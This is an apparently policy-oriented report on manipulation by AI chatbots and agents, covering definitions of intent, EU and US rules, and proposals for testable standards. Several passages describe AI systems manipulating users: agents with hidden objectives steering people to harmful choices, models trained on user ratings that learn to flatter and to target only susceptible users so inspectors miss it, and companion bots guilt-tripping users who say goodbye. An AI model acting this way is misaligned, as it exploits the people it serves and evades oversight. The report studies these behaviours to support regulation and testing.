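Some researchers have tried to define intention without referring to consciousness. Carroll and colleagues summarise a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, in which an agent intends an action if it had alternatives and expected none of them to turn out better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also say that an agent acted in order to bring about an outcome if another action would have been at least as good had the outcome been going to happen whatever the agent did. Ward and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act*.

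Suppose a customer asks a meal-kit company's chatbot to cancel their subscription. The chatbot can confirm in one line or send a long plea about the farmers who depend on the customer. It earns 10 points if the customer stays and 1 point for a short reply. The short reply keeps 20% of customers, and the plea keeps 50%.

- Plain reply: (0.2 × 10) + 1 = 3 points
- Plea: (0.5 × 10) + 0 = 5 points

The chatbot sends the plea. Now suppose that 50% of customers will stay whatever it writes:

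- Plain reply: (0.5 × 10) + 1 = 6 points
- Plea: (0.5 × 10) + 0 = 5 points

When the number of customers who stay is fixed, the plain reply is better, so the chatbot was sending the plea to keep customers. A second chatbot is scored only on how much it sounds like the company's sales staff, and it gets 4 points for the plea and 3 for the plain reply. Fixing the number who stay doesn't change its choice, so it doesn't intend to keep anyone. Yet its customers read the same plea, and just as many of them stay.

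The definition can also separate means from side effects. Suppose the first chatbot's customers would feel guilty whatever it wrote. If they stay because of the guilt, 50% stay either way, and the plain reply scores 6 points to the plea's 5, so the chatbot intended the guilt too. If they stay because the plea mentions a discount they would lose, the plea still scores 5 points to the plain reply's 3, so the guilt was a side effect. The distinction matters because trying to keep a customer isn't manipulative in itself, since a chatbot that makes an honest offer has the same aim.

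The calculation is easy only because the example supplies the points and probabilities. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a language model's picture of the world is not readily accessible, and its planning may not look like planning to influence a person. A tester could instead tell the chatbot that the customer has already agreed to stay and see whether it stops pleading. But the second chatbot would probably stop too, because sales staff don't plead with customers who have agreed to stay, so the tester could mistake imitation for intent.

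### A hidden objective without a script

An experiment can avoid this uncertainty by giving the AI an aim. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents based on GPT-4o. The neutral agent was instructed to help the user. The second had a hidden objective that awarded 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options and none for the best option. The third had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

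Each participant considered three imaginary situations. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that went over budget and one with a low initial price but continuing fees. Others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work, where the harmful options were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself. Participants rated all four options in each situation, talked to the agent for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

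| Result | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shifted to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Shifted towards the best option, purchases | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Shifted towards the best option, emotional problems | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
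| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the agent that had a hidden objective, which would make the gap 26.5 points instead of 33. Some of the harmful shifts were from one harmful option to another.

The list of tactics made no significant difference to how many people shifted to a harmful option. A company could therefore steer its users without instructing its chatbot to use particular tactics, and a rule against such instructions would not stop it. The company would still need to give the chatbot the objective, though, and an inspector who could read the chatbot's instructions would find the objective there.

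The experiment doesn't establish that the objective alone was enough. Both manipulative agents knew the participants' personality traits and were instructed to consider the associated weaknesses. GPT-4o had also presumably learned many tactics from its training data. Sabour and colleagues didn't test an agent that was open about its objective, so the experiment can't show how much hiding it mattered. The participants' choices were also hypothetical.

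The agent with the list mostly used pleasant tactics. It tried to make the user feel good in 45.8% of its replies about emotional problems and 29.8% of its replies about purchases, and used guilt trips in only 5.1% and 2.4%. An inspector who looked only for pleas and threats would have missed most of what it did. More than three-quarters of the people who talked to either manipulative agent described it as helpful.

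Planning may make manipulation even harder to spot. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025) tested agents instructed to lead simulated users to poor decisions. Those that followed a planned strategy scored lower on measures of manipulation, yet the simulated users complied with them more often. Real people might respond differently.

Since then, other researchers have built the hidden objective into their definitions. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates an AI's stated intent, such as helping, from a hidden one, such as selling an upgrade. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a looser definition to experts: influence towards a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding. All three definitions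 fit Sabour and colleagues' agents well because the researchers wrote the agents' objective themselves, but they are harder to apply when nobody has written one.

### Whose intent counts?

At least three parties could have the relevant intent: the developer that trains the model, the business that deploys it, and the model itself.

The deploying business's intent is usually the easiest to prove because it may be written down, as in WhatsApp's hidden help-page text and Amazon's internal document about retaining members who tried to cancel. Such evidence helps decide who deserves a penalty. But a rule that depended on it would reward businesses that gave their chatbots vague instructions, such as to improve retention, and left the chatbots to work out how.

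A developer may be at fault without wanting anyone to be manipulated. The encyclopedia entry describes the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that aiming to get someone to do what you want, while being reckless about how, is enough for manipulation. It suggests a similar standard for software: an algorithm can be manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent it from being so. California's privacy rules come close to this standard by covering a company that knows its design impairs choice and leaves it in place.

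Attributing intent to the model is more controversial. One view is that manipulation requires a human-like intention, so software can't manipulate anyone. Another is that software can manipulate in a looser sense. Klenk avoids the issue by referring to function. A subscription that is hard to cancel functions to lock people in, which explains its design even if no one at the company intended that result. This approach seems the most useful for a regulator, who can investigate what a design achieves and why the company keeps it. Carroll and colleagues add that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, whatever intent the systems have.

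Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people do. It calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly with better information and time to think. This definition depends on the statement's effect, not the speaker's intent, but applying it still requires working out what people would choose under those conditions.

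### How training can produce manipulation nobody planned

Developers often train chatbots by having people rate the chatbots' replies, then adjusting the model to produce more replies like those that score well. A company can also use conversation length as a score. If pleading with users to stay makes conversations longer, this training will make pleading more common, even if nobody at the company has written or read such a plea.

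Carroll and colleagues described several ways AI systems could learn to manipulate people. Models start out with access to manipulative tactics because their training data includes novels and websites full of them. Human raters may prefer an authoritative tone even when the answer is wrong, which would teach the model to sound confident. A recommender rewarded for engagement could start people on a long video series that they finish only because they have already put time into it. Training for results over weeks or months creates more such opportunities, because forming a habit takes more than one recommendation.

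In 2023 these were mostly arguments, but there is now some evidence for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. An inspector posing as an average user would therefore probably miss the manipulation.

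In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Nobody seems to have planned the flattery, so a rule based on intent would hardly have applied until the company noticed it.

One remedy is to train for something other than immediate approval. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month and having the system take the answer into account. The answers would also give a regulator a baseline of what users said in advance they wanted. But a platform that earns money from attention may not like those answers.

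### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025, combines intent and effect. For a system to fall under Article 5(1)(a), four things must be true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
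3. This causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition can be met by either an objective or an effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. But the word "purposefully" in the first condition seems to reintroduce intent. If it refers to a human purpose, the ban would not cover a chatbot that learned from users' ratings to manipulate.

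The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 avoid that result. They cover techniques that are designed to undermine people's autonomy or that objectively aim to, and state that a system can learn such techniques in training without its provider intending it. This is close to Klenk's idea of function. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read "purposefully" more narrowly. The Act's introductory text states that a company need not have intended the harm, but intending the harm is different from intending the technique.

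It is unclear whether a failed attempt counts. A system whose objective is to distort behaviour meets the second condition even if it fails to do so, but it may not meet the third, because nobody has taken a different decision.

The requirement of significant harm is probably the biggest obstacle in practice. An extra minute or so of chat with an AI companion, or $45 more for a hotel, would not normally count as significant harm to one person. But the Act's introductory text allows for harm that builds up over time, so a companion that gradually isolated a lonely user might meet the requirement. For most everyday steering, consumer law looks more promising than Article 5.

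### How developers define it

AI companies also have definitions of manipulation, some of them in the published rules they use to shape their models' behaviour. These definitions differ in much the same way as the philosophical accounts.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind define manipulation by how it works, as influencing people by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". They treat deception as a special case. Their experiments did not have to establish whether Gemini acted deliberately, because the researchers had told it to use manipulative tactics. An inspector who found the same tactics in an ordinary conversation would not have such an instruction as evidence that the model acted deliberately.

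The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec focus more on the assistant's aim. They forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and list psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as examples of steering. An outsider can't easily tell whether a model has an agenda, but can sometimes check whether it left out a relevant fact.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models states that Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which resembles Noggle's norms. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which is consistent with the hidden-influence account. Businesses that build products on Claude may not use it to manipulate users against those users' interests,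 for example through false urgency or threats.

False urgency is the easiest of these to test. If a chatbot tells a customer that an offer ends tonight, an inspector can check the next day whether it ended.

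## Which interface rules are lawmakers writing for chatbots and agents?

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100, would ban dark patterns across the EU, including false claims that a product has almost sold out. It would also regulate subscriptions, addictive features and shopping agents. Several US states and China have written rules for companion chatbots.

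The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU still have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The Act would be a single regulation that applies directly across the EU, replacing the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which each of the 27 member states wrote into national law. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), the Commission can currently coordinate consumer cases but not enforce the rules itself. A parallel proposal would let it fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

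### Ten banned designs and a general test

The proposed Digital Fairness Act blacklists 62 practices as unfair in all circumstances, and ten of them are dark patterns, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The dark patterns include creating a false impression of scarcity, presenting refusal of an offer as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, adds pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups.

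An inspector can see whether a box is already ticked and count how often a pop-up returns, but needs the shop's stock records to check a scarcity claim. The ban on pre-ticked extras seems especially worthwhile because defaults had the largest effect of any design in the cookie-banner experiments and counting steps doesn't detect them.

The item about refusals appears to cover confirmshaming, which California's privacy agency removed from its own list of examples. Applying the item requires a judgement about wording, but it could be useful against chatbots. A companion chatbot that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave" arguably presents the user's choice as the wrong one. The final text's definition of an interface may determine whether the item covers generated messages as well as buttons.

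Designs that are not on the blacklist would face a general test in Article 10(1). As quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it forbids traders to run online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to "materially distort" their economic behaviour. The test does not mention the trader's purpose, and because it covers likely effects, a regulator would not have to find a customer who was misled.

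*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that, under the proposal, continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". A companion app's message that keeps someone in a chat after they have said goodbye could therefore count as distorting economic behaviour, even if they never pay for anything. A regulator would still have to show that the distortion was material. In the farewell experiments, the most effective message kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average, which a company would surely argue is trivial.

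The Commission could add patterns to the blacklist without a new act of Parliament. It could then explicitly ban pleas that follow a user's goodbye, once it had enough evidence. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but think it should extend to the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the power is likely to prompt a legal dispute, because EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a new outright ban might be one.

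### How it relates to Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission before the proposal that existing law already dealt with these harms, according to European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. One of the laws in question is Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It also allows the Commission to issue guidance on three practices:

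- giving some choices more prominence than others
- asking again for a choice the user has already made
- making it harder to leave a service than to join

The third is a symmetry rule, and an inspector could check the second by counting requests.

The companies are right that the new Article 10 largely copies the wording of Article 25, but their argument is weaker on who has to comply. Article 25 applies only to online platforms, which store information for users and spread it to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. A private conversation with a chatbot isn't spread to the public, so many chatbots probably fall outside Article 25. It also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR already covers. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, and Dolejš notes that a company's size would matter only when authorities set the penalty.

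The overlap could mean that Article 25 applies to very little. Under the proposal, references to the 2005 directive in other laws will count as references to the Digital Fairness Act. Article 25 would then exclude whatever the new Act covers, which is nearly all manipulation of consumers by traders. It might still protect people who use a platform for business, such as marketplace sellers.

Goodwin's *A New Era of Digital Fairness* (2025) says EU laws already use several overlapping terms for dark patterns, including "coerce", "subvert" and "materially distort", which has caused confusion and a risk of parallel cases. Reusing the wording of Article 25 should reduce the confusion a little. But it also means the Act has Article 25's main weakness, which is that neither text explains how to tell manipulation from persuasion.

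The Commission's enforcement of Article 25 suggests that the article's broad wording can cover both friction and deception. In October 2025 it reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram put unnecessary steps in the way of people reporting illegal content, a complaint largely about friction. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for deceiving users by selling the blue checkmark, which suggested a verified account, without meaningfully checking who the buyers were.

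### Off switches and exits

Stanciuc reports that companies would have to provide a termination button for every online subscription and let customers cancel online in a few clicks. A free trial could become a paid plan only if the customer actively accepted. Companies would also have to send reminders before renewals, to help people who have forgotten they are subscribed.

"A few clicks" is a less precise standard than the US click-to-cancel rule, since struck down by a court, which compared how hard it is to cancel with how hard it is to sign up. But it may work better where signing up is slow, because a company couldn't use a long sign-up form to justify a long cancellation process. In 2022 Amazon agreed with the European Commission to let Prime members in Europe cancel in two clicks, so a low limit is achievable.

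Customers would also have the right to reach a human, which is the subscription rule that most directly affects customer-service chatbots. An inspector could test compliance by asking for a person and counting the messages and minutes until one replied. A company might provide the termination button in its app but have its chatbot argue with anyone who tried to cancel by chat. Article 29 could help prevent this, because it bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules.

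Adults would be able to switch off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably foresee encouraging it. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, lists endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, daily streaks and misleading notifications. Checking that a switch exists and works is much simpler than deciding which features need one, because that decision can depend on the company's intent or on foreseeable effects.

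The switch's effect in a companion app is harder to predict. A developer can turn off a streak counter because it is a separate feature, but a plea to stay is part of the text the model writes. A company could tell the model not to plead with anyone who had used the switch, and an inspector could check by repeating the farewell audit with and without the switch in use. Replika used a manipulative tactic in 31% of its replies to goodbyes, or about 62 in 200. If 200 more goodbyes with the switch in use drew nearly as many manipulative replies, the switch would be having little effect.

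The main political argument is over whether addictive features should be on or off by default. Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, wants them off and thinks it is wrong to make users turn them off themselves. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the Act for the Greens, fears a new "stupid cookie banner" that makes people accept or refuse features on every site. She also says technology companies had asked for an opt-out. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks for exercise or language learning, and that the switch controlling them would have to be very visible.

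Virkkunen's argument is reasonable for streaks, which people may value because they create a little pressure. It is weaker for farewell tactics, because people did not stay in the chat out of enjoyment. Since most users never change a default setting, having these tactics off at the start would protect far more people and probably annoy very few.

The Commission has proposed a separate law, the EU KIDS Act, that would ban addictive features for children outright. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists AI chatbots among the services the law would cover. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights objects to protecting only minors from practices that harm everyone. Rules that apply only to minors also require more websites to check people's ages, which the group opposes.

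The Digital Fairness Act lets adults count as vulnerable because of their circumstances, such as a serious misfortune that impairs their judgement. A recently bereaved person who relies on a companion chatbot might qualify. Before the Act was proposed, the DSA Observatory (2026) argued for a broader rule making it a breach of professional diligence to exploit the imbalance between companies and consumers online. That rule would cover a chatbot that remembers when its user is lonely, but compliance would be much harder to test than whether a service has a termination button.

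### Shopping agents that must stop and ask

The Act's most original rules concern software that makes contracts for consumers. Article 3 calls this an "automated system" and defines it as software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user without human intervention. This definition does not depend on the AI Act's definition of AI, so it may include simple tools that follow fixed rules, Dolejš reports. It covers both a retailer's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops.

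Under Article 26, people would have to choose one of three settings the first time they used an agent:

1. They confirm every contract.
2. They confirm only some contracts, using criteria they set, such as a maximum price.
3. They confirm nothing, and the agent buys on its own.

Users could change the agent's autonomy setting at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent must give essential information such as the price and the seller's identity. Because users have to choose a setting, no company can make full autonomy the default, though a company might still try to make that option look more attractive.

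Article 26(4)(b) overrides the user's choice when the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the seller. The agent must then disclose this and ask for confirmation. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by the law firm William Fry, describes this as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. According to Dolejš, Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission drew on, sees the disclosure as a way to stop agents becoming "double agents".

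This is a good interface standard because a tester with the company's payment records can check whether the agent asked. Suppose an agent buys 30 household items a month for someone who has chosen full autonomy, and 20 of them come from shops that pay it a commission. The agent would have to ask its user 20 times. An agent funded by subscription fees could buy all 30 without asking, so the rule gives companies a commercial reason to avoid commissions.

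The interruptions may help the user less. Labels had little effect in the e-book experiment, and someone who has approved 19 purchases will probably approve the twentieth without reading the notice.

The rule also treats some harmless cases as conflicts and misses some harmful ones. An agent that earned the same commission from every hotel would have no reason to prefer one, but would still have to ask each time. An agent that still favoured a hotel after its commissions had ended could book it without asking. The swap test could catch that preference, so using both checks would work better than using either alone.

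The Act is also hard to apply to a retailer's own assistant, because the shop gains from every sale the assistant makes. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give a merchant's product preferences as an example of a conflict. If every sale of the shop's own goods counted as a conflict, customers could never really choose the third setting, but excluding all such sales would exempt the assistants with the most obvious motive to steer people.

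Financial services fall outside Article 26, although finance is one of the sectors where Genasci Smith and colleagues would start their duty of loyalty.

The proposal does not settle whether a shop may refuse to deal with an outside agent. In a related American case, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted an order in August 2026 that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by Perplexity. According to Legal 500, the court held on the evidence before it that, under the federal computer-misuse law, the user who directed the agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems. That reasoning helps agents that act on their users' instructions, but it doesn't oblige shops to make their sites easy for agents to use.

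### American timers for companion chatbots

California and New York have focused on reminders. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier version of the bill that would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use a chatbot more.

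New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and protects adults too. A companion must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Both laws also require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

Compliance with a three-hour timer is very easy to measure, but the timer applies to very little of the behaviour that researchers have measured. The farewell experiments lasted less than half an hour, and the most effective tactic worked within two minutes. The timer's effect also depends on what counts as a continuing interaction. If closing the app resets it, someone could spend ten hours with a companion in one day, in four sessions of two and a half hours, and never see the reminder.

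A break reminder can also contain a dark pattern, as ChatGPT's does with its prominent "Keep chatting" button. A similar design might satisfy a rule about when a reminder appears while still steering people to keep chatting. Legislators could borrow from California's privacy regulations, which already have a standard for comparing the prominence of two buttons.

Washington State's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, goes further. It shortens the interval to an hour for minors and requires companies to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques aimed at them. One such technique is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user indicates that they want to end the conversation, use the chatbot less or delete their account.

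Of the American provisions described here, this one comes closest to banning retention attempts. It applies to replies to something the user has said, so an inspector can send a goodbye and examine the reply, as De Freitas and colleagues did. It clearly covers "I exist solely for you", but much less clearly "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which uses curiosity instead of guilt. A company could therefore remove its clingiest replies, keep the curiosity message, which is its most effective, and argue that it had complied. The law also lists statements designed to discourage breaks. That might cover the curiosity message, but a company could dispute whether it intended that effect.

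### China's two-hour reminder and right to exit

China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025. Under the draft, a service must remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. A provider of emotional companionship must give users a convenient way to leave and must not obstruct them. When a user asks to stop, by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly. The final measures followed in 2026 and may differ in detail.

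The exit rule is simpler than Washington's because no one has to classify the emotion in a reply. A companion that answers "goodbye" with a question has not stopped. An inspector could count the messages the companion sends after the user's request. There should be none, or one if a brief farewell is acceptable. Software may mistake a passing remark for a request to leave, so a short confirmation could be useful protective friction.

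The draft also bars providers from adopting certain design goals, including replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology and inducing dependence. Because this rule depends on intent, it would be of little use if a model learned to encourage dependence without anyone planning it.

The table sorts the main provisions by what each one turns on.

| Provision | Turns on | What an inspector would check |
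|---|---|---|
| EU proposal: termination button | Countable feature | Whether the button exists and how many clicks follow |
| EU proposal: pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups | Countable feature | The state of each box; the number of repeated requests |
| EU proposal: choice of agent settings | Countable feature | Whether the agent offers all three before its first purchase |
| EU proposal: agent's conflicts of interest | Countable feature | Payment records, and whether the agent asked |
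| California and New York: reminders | Countable feature | Hours between reminders |
| China's draft: reminder and exit | Countable feature | Hours of use; messages after a request to stop |
| Washington: simulated distress when a minor leaves | Countable feature, with some judgement | Replies to a scripted goodbye |
| EU proposal: Article 10(1) | Effect | Whether the design is likely to distort behaviour |
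| Digital Services Act: Article 25 | Effect | Whether the design impairs free and informed decisions |
| EU proposal: off switch | Intent or foreseeable effect, then a countable feature | Why the feature exists or what it does; whether the switch works |
| Washington: statements designed to discourage breaks | Intent, at least in its wording | Company instructions, training and the replies |
| China's draft: prohibited design goals | Intent | Company documents and training objectives |

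Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, the newer rules mostly don't require significant harm, actual or likely. That makes them easier to enforce, but they sometimes ban a message that bothered nobody.

### Complaints and enforcement so far

The best-known actions against companion apps rely on older laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million because it had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and an effective way to keep children out. That January, advocacy groups had filed a complaint about Replika with the FTC, alleging deceptive marketing and a design that encouraged emotional dependence. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry, without alleging wrongdoing, and ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement.

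Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under its consumer protection and privacy laws. Cases like this one concern safety, age checks and data more than how users leave a conversation, so they provide little guidance on how often a chatbot may plead with a user to stay. The newer statutes could produce clearer precedents because a missing reminder is easier to prove than emotional dependence.

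### Does a ban on pleading restrict free speech?

American companies could object that a chatbot's replies are speech protected by the First Amendment. The objection is weakest against mandatory reminders. Since *Zauderer* in 1985, the Supreme Court has generally allowed governments to make advertisers disclose plain facts about what they sell, and "you are talking to software" is such a fact. A recommendation to take a break is closer to an opinion, so the precedent supports requiring it less clearly.

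A ban on simulated guilt is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because it singles out messages for what they express. Judge Chun told Amazon that the subscription law regulates conduct, but that reasoning fits a chatbot's messages less well. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case left the question open.

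A narrower rule would be easier to defend. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them mail. Each householder, not the government, decided which mail was objectionable. A rule that a companion must stop once its user has said goodbye similarly lets the user decide when the conversation ends, and it leaves the chatbot free to express any emotion until then. On this point, China's exit rule, which doesn't mention guilt or distress, might be easier to defend in an American court than Washington's.

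### Can a company follow all these rules at once?

Companies also complain that state laws differ. Differing reminder intervals are a modest problem, because a company could satisfy California, New York and Washington by reminding everyone hourly, although adults might find that irritating. Differing definitions are more troublesome, since the same general-purpose chatbot might count as a companion in one state and not in another.

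Congress could replace the state laws with one national rule, much as the Digital Fairness Act would replace 27 national regimes. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also planned for federal legislation to override such laws, but exempted those on child safety. That exemption would do more to preserve protections for minors than New York's reminders for adults. A single rule would be cheaper to follow, but if Congress had adopted California's three-hour timer nationwide in 2025, Washington State might not have been able to try regulating how chatbots respond when users try to leave.

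## What would a testable standard contain, and what would it miss?

Washington's law requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from simulating distress when a minor tries to leave. An inspector who sent 300 goodbyes and got two replies simulating distress would still have to decide whether the company's measures were reasonable. A testable standard would specify in advance which messages to send, what to count in the replies and how many failures to allow.

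### Existing proposals

*Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (Busch and Fletcher, 2024), a report for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), sets out ten principles for regulating harmful designs. Designs whose harm is easy to foresee, such as pre-ticked boxes, would be banned, so that companies can comply without studying their effects. Where the effects are harder to predict, companies would owe customers a level of care that fits the risk. The largest platforms would also have to test important design decisions and keep the results for regulators. None of these rules would require proof of intent.

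Busch and Fletcher suggest running an A/B test to see whether a design changes what people choose, then a short survey to check whether people understood the options and are content with their choice. They don't specify how easy something must be to count as "easy", beyond noting that fewer steps are generally easier. Their advice is based on many experiments on defaults, prominence and extra clicks, but nobody has tested the proposed rules together. The project's supporters included Amazon, TikTok and regulators such as Britain's Ofcom.

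In *The Right to Friction*, Valente worries about chatbots that are too easy to use because they agree with everything and never challenge anyone. The post appeared on Futurium, a European Commission website that publishes users' contributions, so it isn't Commission policy. Valente proposes that companies with many regular users report three figures: a "Deliberation Deficit Index", a questionnaire score for users' ability to form and keep human relationships, and the share of sessions in which users ask the AI to challenge them.

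Software could probably count the requests for a challenge, but the deficit is much harder to measure. Valente subtracts the friction the AI provides from the friction a person needs to think for themselves, multiplies any shortfall by the person's autonomy, and adds up the result over time. If someone needs 5 units and gets 2, then ten hours at full autonomy produce a deficit of (5 − 2) × 1 × 10 = 30. But nobody has defined a unit of friction. The formula also gives a person with half the autonomy a deficit of only 15, although Valente argues that disadvantaged people build up the deficit fastest. The post has no test data, and Valente discloses that AI helped to draft it.

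Wang (2026), in *Pingquanqi (平权器)*, proposes letting an AI agent add a limited amount of friction to each session with a user who seems too dependent. The agent could decline to suggest a next step up to three times, each time asking what the user wants to do, and could offer up to two counterarguments. After that it would respond normally. Wang, an independent researcher, has not tested the design on users or calibrated its thresholds. One formula divides the number of questions a user asks by the number of statements they make, then multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the number of turns. A score above 2 triggers friction. Someone who asked six questions and made two statements in eight turns would score (6 ÷ 2) × ln 8, or about 6.2, so ordinary fact-finding would trigger it.

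Better evidence supports a limit on interruptions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated customers. Limiting an agent to between one and three questions preserved 86% to 94% of its task score and reduced the demand on the customer's attention by 36% to 73%. In this measure, each question counts as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it isn't worth asking. A clear question that only the customer can answer might count as 1.2 units, and a rambling one about something already in the order record might count as 2.3. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human raters agreed with the measure 75% of the time about which took more effort, excluding ties.

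The limit did not apply to confirmations that the company's policy required, but an agent that added an optional request to one of these messages used up one of its allowed questions. A standard could usefully borrow this rule, because it stops a company from avoiding the limit by attaching a sales offer to a safety check. However, the study measured effort rather than manipulation, and simulated customers can't get annoyed and leave.

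### What standards bodies have published

No standards body appears to have published a numerical limit on manipulation by chatbots. The closest document is the *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026) from IEEE, an international engineering association. It covers AI companions, assistants and agents. The subjects of its 29 recommendations include manipulation, emotional dependency and flattery that keeps people engaged, according to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*.

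*Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) lists some remedies that could become tests, such as reminding users during long sessions that the system only simulates empathy, and steering distressed users towards human help. McStay, who chaired the working group, accepts that its document will have little effect until regulators refer to it in their own codes and guidance.

ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* may come closer to a measurable standard because, according to its summary, it will contain requirements and "key indicators". It is still a draft, and the German standards institute's listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gave 7 September 2026 as the deadline for public comments. IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* began in 2017 and remains unfinished. It would require organisations to document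 that they had taken adequate steps to prevent harm. Those documents would be evidence more about the organisations' procedures than about what their systems do.

Japan has a working certification scheme, but it is for websites. The Non Deceptive Design Association (ダークパターン対策協会, 2025) began reviewing sites on 15 October 2025. The following January, the software company FORUM8 (2026) announced that it had received the first certificate. In its slides, the association distinguishes deliberate dark patterns from negligent ones, such as accurate text that is confusing enough to mislead.

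### Protective friction

A rule of least effort, which always prefers the design with the fewest steps, would be easy to test but often harmful. It would favour an agent that pays for a flight without asking, and a chatbot that can misread one message and delete ten years of photographs without confirming the request.

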